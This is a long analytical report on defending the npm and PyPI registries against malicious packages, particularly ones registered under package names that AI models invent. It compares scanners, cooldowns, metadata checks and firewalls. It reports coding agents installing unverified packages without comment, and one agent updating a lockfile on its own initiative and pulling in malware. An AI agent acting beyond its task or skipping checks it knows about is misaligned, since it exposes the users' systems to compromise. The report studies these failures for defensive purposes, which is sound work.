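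Some legitimate packages look like malware to a scanner. Tools for testing a company's defenses contain code for breaking in, and programs that scramble code to protect it from copying produce unreadable text similar to what attackers use. npm calls this dual-use content and asks publishers to declare it by adding a field to the package's `package.json` file and including a text file called `DISCLOSURE` that explains what the package can do and why (npm, 2026). The declaration may lead to additional scans and a review by npm's staff, and it does not guarantee that npm will release the package.

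The publisher of a dual-use package must also confirm each release with a second login step. Trusted publishing is an acceptable method under GitHub's announcement, but npm's policy is stricter. A trusted workflow may stage a dual-use package but may not release it directly.

OpenSourceMalware objects, correctly, that no attacker will ever file a declaration, so the paperwork falls entirely on honest security researchers. But the declaration is meant to reduce false alarms among honest packages, and it can do that without catching attackers. Publishers can withdraw a declaration, contrary to another of OpenSourceMalware's complaints, but only after npm staff review the request. A more serious gap is that npm has not said whether the policy covers the test packages that researchers publish every day to look for dependency confusion.

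### PyPI's reports and quarantine

On PyPI, the search for malware begins after a package is released. Security researchers scan new packages with their own tools and report what they find. They used to email their reports to a group of four administrators (PyPI, *Inbound Malware Volume Report*, 2023). In March 2024, PyPI added a reporting button to each project's page for logged-in users (PyPI, *Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). By that August, PyPI had received 498 reports through the button and 403 through an interface for researchers' programs (PyPI, 2024).

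When a PyPI administrator agreed with a report, the main remedy was originally to delete the project. Deletion is very hard to reverse, so a mistake could do lasting damage. Since August 2024, administrators have also been able to quarantine a project. This removes it from the index that package managers read, so it cannot be installed, and stops its owner from changing it. An administrator can then delete or restore the project.

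By the end of December 2024, PyPI administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. Its owner had obscured the code, against PyPI's rules, and corrected this when asked. This suggests that the reports administrators act on are rarely wrong.

PyPI next planned to quarantine projects automatically when enough credible reports arrived. One option was to require reports from two trusted researchers, or one trusted researcher and one ordinary user. Some version of this was running by spring 2026, when attackers published infected releases of two popular packages, `litellm` and `telnyx`. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the times.

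| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total exposure | How the quarantine began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `litellm` | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min | Response to 13 user reports |
| `telnyx` | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min | Automatically, after trusted reports |

The automatic quarantine took longer, presumably because it had to wait for enough reports. Users downloaded the infected versions of `litellm` more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked those versions.

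In 2025, PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66 percent of them within four hours and 92 percent within a day (PyPI, 2025). The slowest took four days. The workload has since grown. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counts more than 2,800 reports in the year between two conferences, and more than 900 new projects a day. That daily figure is nearly three times PyPI's average net growth since 2023, partly because the pace has risen and partly because net growth subtracts the projects PyPI deletes. PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, supported by volunteers (Hopper, 2026, *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*).

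PyPI's response times are measured from when somebody files a report. `litellm` had about 1,700 installations a minute, so somebody was bound to notice quickly. A package under an invented name may have a few installations a day, and its discovery depends almost entirely on researchers' scans. These scans can be fast, as they were for the package that Anthropic's model published by accident, but there was little for them to detect in the empty `inbox.ru` projects of 2025.

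PyPI would need to change its upload process before it could scan packages the way npm does. Hopper explains that a PyPI upload is final as soon as the file arrives. A proposal called PEP 694 would let publishers upload files to a private session before releasing them together, which would give PyPI time to scan them. Hopper does not expect the change before 2027. The upload checks that PyPI added in 2026 reject badly formed archives but do not look for malware.

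### Why PyPI switched off its earlier checks

PyPI introduced its own malware checks in 2020 and disabled them two years later. *Taming bad Python packages*, by the software security company Chainguard, describes two of them. One searched `setup.py`, the file that pip runs when it builds a package, for suspicious patterns. The other looked for suspicious changes in a package's ownership.

For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed two PyPI maintainers and an academic who studies malicious packages. The maintainers said PyPI's malware checks had produced so many false alarms that they were of little or no use.

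A PyPI administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, but removing about 20 malicious packages a week already took that long, at roughly a minute each. The administrators therefore considered even a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent too high, although it would have produced only two false alarms among 20,000 weekly releases. PyPI has since hired a safety engineer, so it could probably tolerate a few more false alarms today.

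The maintainers also doubted that scanning was worth the effort, because many malicious packages had almost no downloads except by mirrors and a skilled attacker could always evade a scanner. They wanted a check only for frequent, low-effort attacks. Slopsquatting weakens the argument about downloads, because a model that keeps recommending a name can lead users to a package they would not otherwise find.

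### Three ways to inspect a package

Static analysis examines code without running it. The simplest kind compares a file's hash with those of known malware, which identifies exact copies but fails if the attacker changes a single character. Rules catch more variants by searching for patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and starts it. Machine-learning detectors combine many such features into a score, and an operator sets the score that triggers an alert. All of these methods are fast, but rules and machine-learning detectors can flag legitimate programs, which also run commands and contact servers.

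Behavioural sandboxing runs the package on an isolated computer and records which files it reads and which addresses it contacts. This can expose malicious behaviour in code that looks harmless when read. The method is slower, and it detects only what the package does during the test. It can also be dangerous if the isolation is poor, as it was for the security company that lost credentials to the package from Anthropic's model.

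In model-based review, a language model reads the code and judges what it is for. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) tests whether 13 models can detect a malicious package, name the type of attack and identify the code responsible. Identifying the code matters most to a registry with few staff, because a reviewer who knows where to look can check an alert quickly. *CHASE* uses several model-driven agents to analyze a suspicious package. Having a model read every upload costs more than applying rules, so a registry might reserve it for packages that a cheaper check has flagged.

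### How accurate are the detectors?

Vu and colleagues tested three scanning tools, including PyPI's own pattern check, on 168 known malicious Python packages, 1,430 popular packages and 986 chosen at random. The tools raised at least one false alarm on between 15 and 97 percent of legitimate packages, and sometimes flagged legitimate packages more often than malicious ones. Requiring stronger evidence before counting an alert reduced the false alarms, but the tools then missed too much malware to be useful.

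According to Chainguard's published file counts, the popular packages in the test contained about 115 Python files each, compared with 17 in the random packages and 8 in the malicious ones. Larger packages give a scanner more chances to raise a false alert, which made the test harder for the tools. The random packages are therefore a better guide to how a scanner would treat first releases, which are usually small.

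Newer detectors do much better. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) trained a machine-learning detector and set its threshold to allow false alarms on 0.1 percent of harmless packages. They ran it for 37 days on 91,949 packages collected from PyPI, about 2,500 a day. On average, it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms a day, so slightly more than half of its alerts were correct. One person could check a day's alerts, fewer than five, in well under an hour.

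This is stronger evidence than a benchmark because the detector had to work on real uploads, where malware is rare. It doesn't show how many malicious packages the detector missed, since nobody knew the true total. PyPI received more than five malware reports a day in 2025, about twice as many as the detector found per day. This is only a rough hint that the detector missed many packages, because the periods differ and several people may report the same package.

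Attackers can also disguise their code. Montaruli and colleagues automatically rewrote malicious packages to look different but behave the same, and the rewritten versions got past several leading detectors 87 percent of the time. Adding such packages to the training data made their own detector 2.5 times more robust. On 122,398 uploads over 80 days, the retrained detector found six more disguised packages than before but two fewer undisguised ones. Detectors tested only on old malware will therefore tend to look more effective than they would be against an attacker who adapts.

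### How many alerts would be false?

Because most uploads are legitimate, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose a registry receives *N* uploads a day, a share *p* of which are malicious, and its scanner flags a share *d* of the malicious uploads and a share *f* of the legitimate ones. The scanner will raise *N × p × d* correct alerts and *N × (1 − p) × f* false ones a day.

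GitHub put npm's volume in April 2026 at more than 30,000 published packages a day, "hundreds" of them malicious. The table assumes 300 malicious packages a day. For PyPI, it uses Larson's figure of 900 new projects a day and assumes that 8 are malicious, which treats each report as concerning a different new project. The table also assumes that the scanner catches 90 percent of malware, which is a guess. It assumes that each alert takes ten minutes to review, that a reviewer spends six hours a day on alerts, five days a week, and that the registry needs reviewers on duty every day.

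| Registry | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are false | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 15% | 270 | 4,455 | 94% | 184 |
| npm | 1% | 270 | 297 | 52% | 22 |
| npm | 0.1% | 270 | 30 | 10% | 12 |
| PyPI, new projects | 15% | 7 | 134 | 95% | 5.5 |
| PyPI, new projects | 1% | 7 | 9 | 55% | 0.6 |
| PyPI, new projects | 0.1% | 7 | 1 | 11% | 0.3 |

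At a false-positive rate of 15 percent, the best that Vu and colleagues measured, neither registry could keep up with the reviews. At 0.1 percent, the rate Montaruli and colleagues aimed for, most of the review work comes from real malware, so a more accurate scanner would barely reduce the number of reviewers needed. At that rate, reviewing the results of a PyPI scan limited to new projects would take about a third of one person's time. Most organisations could spare that time, but PyPI's only full-time safety engineer already has a full workload.

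The results for npm depend heavily on how much malware there is. OpenSourceMalware cites a Sonatype figure of about 46 malicious npm packages a day for earlier in 2026, far below GitHub's "hundreds". At 46 a day, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would make 88 percent of alerts false. Review time matters just as much. PyPI's administrators spent less than a minute on over 95 percent of reports in 2023 and 2024, but somebody else had already found the suspicious code for them. If each alert took one minute to review, npm would need about two reviewers at the 1 percent rate instead of 22.

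A registry can avoid most of this labour by blocking packages without review, but its mistakes then harm honest publishers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, npm would wrongly block about 30 packages a day, or 11,000 a year. The scanner would also miss 30 malicious packages a day. If each malicious package had the same 10 percent chance of getting through, a slopsquatter who uploaded ten could expect one to get through.

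### GitHub's change of course in 2026

GitHub had used a similar calculation in April to explain why a person confirmed each detection before npm acted. It argued that even a 1 percent false-alarm rate "would disrupt hundreds of legitimate publishes daily". Less than four months later, GitHub announced that npm would block packages before release.

OpenSourceMalware argues that npm must have automated the decision it had called too risky to automate, because people cannot review hundreds of detections a day within five minutes. It takes the dual-use policy as a sign that npm expects to block legitimate packages by mistake. It also thinks npm probably still uses the same scanner and now runs it before release instead of after.

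The two statements are easier to reconcile than OpenSourceMalware suggests. Five minutes is the typical delay across all packages, most of which are not flagged. npm can still hold doubtful packages for as long as a person needs to review them, and block automatically only when it is very confident. GitHub does not say how many packages fall into each group, so outsiders cannot tell how often the decision is automatic.

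A false alarm also does less harm before release than after. In July 2025, npm wrongly removed Stylus, a widely used tool for writing web page styles. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* describes about 12 hours in which developers who relied on Stylus could not build their software. If npm's scanner wrongly holds a new version of such a package today, users can keep installing the previous one, so a somewhat higher false-alarm rate is tolerable.

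OpenSourceMalware wanted GitHub to name the scanner and publish its start date, its detection and false-alarm rates, and how long appeals take. It searched GitHub's other announcements from the same day and found none of this information. GitHub has a fair reason to keep the scanner itself secret, since an attacker with a copy could test packages against it. Publishing error rates and the number of blocked packages would carry little of that risk and would show whether npm's scanner does better than the one it ran before July.

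In the only public test so far, npm released the four packages that Eriksen found in September. ITPro reports that the malicious file's hash had already been public for months. The file came from an attack in May that pushed 639 infected versions of the `@antv` packages to npm within an hour. Comparing hashes takes less computation than any other check, so this looks like a failure of npm's process rather than a limit of scanning.

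### What a scan at upload misses

A scan at upload can check only what the package contains at the time. Some attackers keep the harmful code elsewhere, as in the PhantomRaven packages, which listed a dependency hosted on the attacker's own server. A scanner could reasonably flag any dependency hosted outside the registry, but flagging all downloads would raise many false alarms, since legitimate packages also fetch large files when someone installs or first uses them.

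A first scan also cannot catch malware that the attacker adds weeks later. npm scans later versions too, and can compare each new version with the old one. By then, however, the package has users and some history, and tools that rate packages by age will rate it as safer.

A sandbox that only installs a package will miss payloads that run only on import. Static analysis can catch them if it covers every file, not just the install scripts. A sandbox can also import the package, but it will still miss code that waits for a certain date, country or type of computer. OpenSourceMalware doubts that npm can run tests thorough enough to catch such code within five minutes.

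Malware that passes the first scan can stay in a registry for a long time. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reports eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023 and researchers had exposed by October 2026. Registries can remove such packages sooner by rescanning old packages whenever their detection improves. They also need to act on what others find. OpenSourceMalware says thousands of packages reported by credible researchers are still on npm.

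### Does a slopsquatted package look different to a scanner?

PyPI's incident report says that most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, often typosquats. A scanner that works on those should work about equally well on a slopsquatted package, since a package's name doesn't affect what its code does.

Scanners have less evidence beyond the code when an AI model invented the package's name. After an account takeover, a scanner can compare the infected version with the last clean one, and since 2025 PyPI has flagged likely typosquats by name when someone creates a project. A package with an invented name may allow neither comparison, leaving only the code and an account history that may look like any beginner's.

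A new package has no users yet, so holding it for a day inconveniences only its publisher. A registry could therefore use a more sensitive threshold for first releases than for updates. Montaruli and colleagues tested this kind of adjustment with a large software company that monitored 1,596 packages. With the detector set to allow a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the company had to check only 1.24 false alarms a day. On PyPI's 900 new projects a day, the same setting would produce about 89 false alarms, enough to occupy three or four reviewers. PyPI can't staff that for all new projects, but it could for a small group that deserves more suspicion.

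### Using invented names to set priorities

Uploads under names that models are known to invent would be good candidates for closer review. Somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study in a little over six months, or about one a week. Checking all 25 by hand, at ten minutes each, would have taken about four hours. If people registered the same share of names over the same period, a list ten times as long would produce nine or ten uploads a week.

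Reviewing these uploads is easier on honest publishers than blocking the names, because someone who happens to choose an invented name waits a few hours but can still use it. A registry could therefore review uploads under a long list of names, including those that only one model has invented, and prohibit only the few that many models invent.

A scanner's alert is also more likely to be correct when the package's name matches an invented one. If 1 percent of all new packages were malicious, and a scanner caught 90 percent of malware with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 48 percent of its alerts would be correct. If 4 percent of the packages with invented names were malicious, as 1 of Churilov's 25 was, 79 percent of its alerts on those packages would be correct. But one case is far too few to establish the 4 percent, and Churilov did not inspect 22 of the 25 packages.

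A registry could use its log of failed requests to find names that its own tests of models had missed, including those that spread through agent skills. The log would not help find a name that an attacker registered before steering any model towards that name.

npm could apply the list through its existing option of holding a package for manual review. PyPI has no such stage, but it could place a matching project in quarantine as soon as somebody creates it, and lift the quarantine after an administrator has looked at the code. To catch a harmless first release followed by a harmful update, either registry would have to keep the flag on the package and review its later versions as well, at least until it had built up a genuine history.

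## Do install-time checks and waiting periods help?

A malicious package that passes the registry's scan still has to get through the user's package manager, which controls whether the package is installed and whether its code runs straight away. Since 2025, package managers have run fewer install scripts, and many can now apply a cooldown, which blocks package versions published less than a set time ago. The registry supplies the data for these checks, mainly upload times, download counts and malware advisories. Script limits and cooldowns work well against takeovers of popular packages, which somebody usually notices within hours, but do much less against a package that sits unnoticed under an invented name.

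### What npm version 12 prevents

Version 12 of the npm program, released in July 2026, blocks install scripts, dependencies from Git repositories, and dependencies from web addresses outside the registry unless the user allows them. The block on web addresses would have stopped PhantomRaven's hidden dependencies even if a user had approved their scripts.

GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the block also covers compilation triggered by a `binding.gyp` file, which describes how to compile C or C++ code. npm used to start the compiler when a package contained this file, even if the package listed no install script. Without this part of the change, attackers could have moved their code into that file.

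Users can approve a blocked script with a command, and npm records the approval in the project's `package.json` file. In January 2025, pnpm made install scripts opt-in, according to the personal blog blog.stephane-robert.info. It is also stricter than npm, because by default an installation fails if a dependency has an unapproved build script.

The new default does not block code that runs on import, because npm does not control what a program does once it is running. It therefore helps only people who notice a wrong package before they use it.

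Coding agents leave little time to notice a mistake. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, described below, tested agents with an ordinary request to install a project's dependencies and then check the result by importing the main module, which leaves only seconds between installation and import. By default, pip users don't have even that gap when a package is built from source, because pip still runs the publisher's code during the build.

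Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware expects developers to approve blocked scripts blindly because they want their software to build (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*). He also fears that honest publishers will adopt odd workarounds, which would make malware harder to tell apart from their packages. Blind approval seems especially likely with an invented name, since the user believes the package is the one the model recommended and needs its script to work.

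### How a cooldown treats a brand-new name

To apply a cooldown, the package manager gets the upload times of a package's versions from the registry, discards every version younger than the limit, and installs the newest one left. For a package with a long history, the user gets a slightly older version and may not notice. If the package appeared an hour ago, no version is left. A strict cooldown then stops with an error, while a loose one installs the new version anyway.

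Waiting periods, or cooldowns, only work if the registry publishes upload times. Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) finds that the first package managers to add cooldowns were those whose registries already published these times. PyPI added upload times to its index in 2022. npm has had them for years, but only in a package's full record, which can be several megabytes for a popular package.

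The table draws on Nesbitt's survey and the package managers' own announcements. Dependabot is a GitHub service that proposes updates to a project's dependencies.

| Tool | Delay available since | Default in late 2026 | What happens to a brand-new package |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | February 2026 | Off | Refused only if the user has set a delay |
| pnpm | September 2025 | One day | Installed, unless the user has set the delay explicitly |
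| pip | January 2026 | Off | Refused only if the user has set a limit |
| uv | December 2025 | Off | Refused only if the user has set a limit |
| Dependabot | July 2025 | Three days | Not affected, because Dependabot updates dependencies a project already has |

The dates for pip and uv show when each first offered a comparable option. uv accepted a fixed cutoff date earlier, and pip began with fixed dates and later added delays such as "seven days".

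pnpm's row matters most here, because its default looks as if it would stop a freshly registered name. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* says that new packages will not be resolved until they are a day old. But the built-in delay is loose. According to the release notes for pnpm 11.1.3, when the package manager has to pick a version that is too new, it adds that version to the project's list of exemptions, prints one message and continues. If the user sets the delay explicitly, even to the same 24 hours, pnpm becomes strict. It then asks a person at a terminal for permission and aborts when no person is there to answer, which is how coding agents often run it.

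Dependabot's delay became the default in July 2026. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) states that the delay applies to ordinary version updates, while security updates still open immediately. It therefore doesn't apply when a developer or an agent first installs a package. None of the five defaults in the table stops someone from installing a package with an invented name an hour after an attacker registers it.

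Few projects turn on a delay themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot between July 2025 and April 2026, before the default changed. Only 135 (9 percent) adopted the option. Of the 75 adoptions that the researchers identified as motivated only by security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool. Most projects that set a general delay chose seven days.

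### How many past attacks would a delay have stopped?

Cooldowns look very effective in studies of past incidents. Nesbitt cites William Woodruff, who examined ten supply chain attacks in November 2025 and found that eight had lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviewed 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concluded that a delay could have filtered out most of them. In one, the attacker's versions of `chalk`, `debug` and other packages were online for about two hours.

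The most detailed count is in *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious versions of 15 packages on npm and PyPI. The versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day cooldown 40. A three-day cooldown would also have kept out 40, because the longest known exposure was 2.5 days. Nobody knows when the registry removed the remaining version.

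All 41 were new versions of existing packages, mostly popular ones. A new version of a popular package reaches many machines within minutes, the package's maintainer may notice a release they did not make, and security companies watch these packages closely. GitHub writes that a cooldown does little against a longer-term attack, such as a dormant back door.

A squatted package can escape attention because it has no maintainer to raise the alarm and few users to complain. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) ran a new detector on PyPI and found 219 malicious packages that were missing from OSV and from the database of the security company Snyk. It counted 39,420 downloads of these packages in three months, an average of fewer than 200 each. PyPI removed all 219 after the researchers reported them. A user who waited three days before installing one of them would have benefited only if somebody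 had found it by then.

### Two invented names and a three-day delay

Suppose an attacker registers two invented names on the same day and puts malware under both. A developer with a strict three-day cooldown tries to install the first package an hour after its upload. Another developer with the same setting tries to install the second sixty days after its upload.

| | First package | Second package |
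|---|---|---|
| Age when requested | 1 hour | 60 days |
| What the cooldown does | Refuses it | Allows it |
| If the registry removed the malware on day 2 | A second attempt on day 4 also fails | The package has already gone |
| If nobody has noticed the malware | A second attempt on day 4 installs it | The first attempt installs it |

The cooldown makes a lasting difference to the first developer only if somebody finds the malware before that developer tries again. It makes no difference to the second developer, even if somebody has already found the malware.

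Suppose a user requests a malicious package at time *R* after its upload, the registry removes it at time *T* after upload, and the cooldown lasts *D*. Without a cooldown, the user installs the malware if *R < T*. With one, the user installs it if *D ≤ R < T*. The cooldown therefore stops only requests made while the package is younger than *D*.

Requests for an invented name probably arrive at a fairly steady rate, since models recommend the name regardless of when someone registered it. If so, the cooldown stops a share *D/T* of the harmful requests, or all of them if the registry removes the package before the delay ends. The table applies this to four malicious packages or groups of packages from earlier sections.

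| Case | Time online | Stopped by three days | Stopped by seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package that Anthropic's model published by accident | About 1 hour | 100% | 100% |
| `crossenv` on npm | 13 days | 23% | 54% |
| Oldest PhantomRaven packages after the first removals | About 8 weeks | 5% | 13% |
| Python package that stole Amazon credentials | About 44 months | 0.2% | 0.5% |

These shares are upper limits, because a developer whose first attempt fails may try again a few days later. Waiting periods are much more effective against account takeovers. Automatic updates bring many users to the new version at once, so most requests come in the first few days.

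Churilov's registration data support the same conclusion. In a November check of the registries, half of the unpublished names that somebody had registered were at least 102 days old. A cooldown of a few days would have let users install those packages, whatever they contained.

A package manager could impose a longer delay on new names than on new versions. For example, it could refuse any package first released less than 30 days ago, but accept a week-old version of an established one. The registry already publishes the dates this requires. A 30-day delay would have blocked `crossenv` for the whole time it was available, and the older PhantomRaven packages for about half of that time. The delay would inconvenience people who want a brand-new package, but they could exempt it by name.

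Attackers can respond by uploading a harmless package and letting it age. A cooldown on each new version still helps somewhat, because the delay restarts with the malicious update. Scanners get a few days to compare the update with the harmless version while users continue to receive the harmless one.

### Who finds the malware if everyone waits?

Cooldowns depend on somebody else examining a package first. In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) objects that the evidence for cooldowns comes from attackers who expect their targets to update quickly. If most users waited a week, attackers could write malware that stays quiet for longer, and fewer early victims would notice it.

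Victims find some attacks, as the users who reported `litellm` did. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes another victim of that attack, a company where a coding agent had updated a project's lockfile on its own initiative, which pulled in the malware. People noticed because the computer was under an unusual load. The project was outside the systems the company monitored.

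Much of the detection, however, comes from security companies and researchers who fetch new packages within minutes to scan them, and they would have no reason to wait. The objection from insanitybit is also weaker for slopsquatting than for takeovers, because a package with a handful of users would have few victims to report it anyway. Universal waiting would therefore reduce detection only slightly.

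However, more time doesn't help a scanner that lacks the right rule. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* points out that tools like its own GuardDog can find a malicious package only when their rules cover the signs the attacker leaves. A delay helps more if the registry uses that time to rescan packages with new rules.

A registry can also impose the delay itself. gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages, hides new releases for 48 hours from users who add `/cooldown` to the server's address in their settings. Nesbitt notes that this works without updating Bundler, Ruby's dependency manager. PyPI or npm could offer a second address like this that lists only older packages, and companies could point their coding agents at it. Scanners would use the ordinary address and see everything immediately.

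New versions often fix security holes, so waiting can leave a project vulnerable for longer. Dependabot and several package managers therefore offer exemptions. This is rarely a problem for a package that a project has never used, which is another reason to make the delay longer for new names than for updates.

### PyPI's 14-day limit on old releases

PyPI's July 2026 rule against adding files to releases more than 14 days old also uses the age of a release, but it protects established packages from intruders. PyPI knew of no attacker who had added malware to an old release, and thought this was likely because attackers didn't know they could. The rule also saves administrators from sorting out releases in which only some files contain malware.

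PyPI's rule that closes releases to new files has no effect on an attacker who registers an AI-invented name. The malicious file goes into the first release on the first day, and a project's owner can always publish another version. PyPI also advises users not to rely on the rule yet, because no public interface shows whether a release is closed to new files.

### What a package's metadata can reveal

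A package manager or coding tool can also check a package's record and warn about anything that seems unusual, but each of the four most common signals has a weakness.

| Signal | Who supplies it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the first release | The registry | An attacker only has to wait |
| Number of downloads | The registry | Mirrors, scanners and mistaken users all add to it |
| Number of maintainers | The registry | PyPI's public project data does not show it |
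| Linked source repository | The publisher | Anyone can list somebody else's repository |

Download counts can even be misleading. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, report that the `sklearn` package on PyPI had 1.77 million downloads in a month, although it is only a deprecated stub with instructions to install `scikit-learn`, the library that people import as `sklearn`. `tdqm`, a misspelling of the popular `tqdm`, appears in more than 960 public requirements files. A check based on popularity would accept both.

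In the most direct test of metadata warnings against names that models suggest, Raj and Sahu (August 2026) compared their classifier, which relies mostly on the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, with a one-line rule that flags a package if *either* is missing. On F1, a score that combines missed packages with false alarms and reaches 1 when there are neither, the rule averaged 0.99 and the classifier 0.98. Changing the rule to require both to be missing lowered its score to 0.55.

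These scores are weaker evidence than they seem because each model's test set contained only 2 to 12 invented names. They also measure how well the rules separate invented names from established packages, which is easier than separating a slopsquatted package from an honest new one. Raj and Sahu did not test the classifier against an attacker who adds a GitHub link and a second maintainer, but they expect this might easily fool it.

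The classifier also flagged legitimate projects, including Mozilla's `taskgraph` and `haystack`, the old name of a project that has since moved to `haystack-ai`. Both were borderline, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 means certainly fake, but a user would have received the same warning as for malware. Raj and Sahu count at least 30 flagged names on PyPI that they had not checked individually.

Legitimate new packages fare worst under these checks. A new package has no GitHub link in its record if its author forgot to add one, and PyPI's public data leaves out the maintainers. Its name is also missing from the fixed list of 15,000 popular packages that the classifier uses for comparison. Raj and Sahu expect such packages to look suspicious for months. A registry could supply better data by publishing a project's creation date, its number of maintainers and the age of the owner's account in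 the same index that package managers already read. Of these, only the ages of the project and the account would hinder an attacker, who would have to wait for them to increase.

Malware advisories produce far fewer false alarms, but they cover only malware that somebody has already found. The GitHub Advisory Database added more than 6,500 npm malware advisories in the year to May 2026, about 18 a day. GitHub said hundreds of malicious npm packages were published daily over the same period, so most apparently never receive an advisory, although the two figures may count versions differently. Checking advisories is most useful for catching packages that remain on mirrors or in lockfiles after a registry has removed them.

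### Do coding agents heed warnings?

A warning works only if whoever runs the command reads it. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of a model and one of four harnesses, the programs that let models run commands. They planted twelve kinds of trap in the setup instructions of Python projects, such as misspelled package names and the addresses of unknown package servers, and asked each agent to set up the projects. None of the harnesses checked packages against a registry before installing them.

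Agents caught crude misspellings in nearly every run but did worse with plausible variants such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`. Nearly all agents accepted packages from unknown servers. The same model could behave differently in another harness. With a package server on the local machine, one model caught the trap in all 10 runs in one harness and in 9 of 30 runs in another. The results reversed when the server was on the public internet.

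In one run, an agent installed `tdqm` without comment. When the researchers later asked whether it had verified the package, it gave a full account of the checks it had skipped. The models evidently knew what to check but did not do it unprompted. Telling them to be careful helped only with the danger the instruction named. A fixed program that checked names, sources and versions before each installation closed most of the gap. The traps did not include plausible invented names, which should be harder to spot than misspellings because there is no correct spelling to compare them with.

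Agents respond better when a tool blocks an action and provides an alternative. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a program that inspects each dependency an agent is about to write into a project file. If the version is outdated or the package does not exist, the program blocks the change and sends the agent a correction. Claude Opus 5.5 switched to the newest version in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an old one, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 52 of 54. Without the program, DeepSeek once looked up the newest version of a database package and still chose a much older one "for predictability".

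The 93 and 96 percent success rates apply only to outdated versions. Sharma and colleagues did not measure how agents react when the program reports that a package does not exist. The program also gives limited protection against slopsquatting. It does not check commands without a version number, so `npm install <invented-name>` would pass. It also accepts a package that an attacker has already registered if the agent requests the newest version. If the agent requests an older one, the program directs it to the latest release, which a cooldown would hold back. A tool of this kind should therefore recommend the newest version that is old enough to pass the cooldown.

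### GitHub's package firewall

A company that cannot rely on its agents to read warnings can enforce rules on the network instead. On October 20, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a package firewall that sits between the registry and the machines that install packages, including build servers and coding agents. Administrators choose a cooldown, checks against the GitHub Advisory Database, and a check for packages that have lost their attestations. Users can ask for an exception when the firewall blocks a package by mistake.

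Of these checks, only the cooldown is likely to stop a newly registered invented name, because the package won't have an advisory until someone discovers it and has no earlier attestation to lose. Zorz (2026), in *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*, reports that the firewall takes release dates from the package's metadata and that a company can set its own delay. A company could choose a much longer delay than Dependabot's three days, but that delay would also apply to updates unless the firewall's custom policies can treat new names separately.

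For now the firewall covers only npm packages and only customers of GitHub Enterprise Cloud, a paid service for companies, so it doesn't cover the Python packages that models get wrong most often. Customers also have to set each machine to use it. GitGuardian warns that an agent may fetch packages from a public index even where a company normally uses a private mirror, and Bagmar and Saraf's agents connected to unknown servers by following project instructions. To stop agents from bypassing the firewall, a company would also have to block its machines from connecting directly to the public registries.
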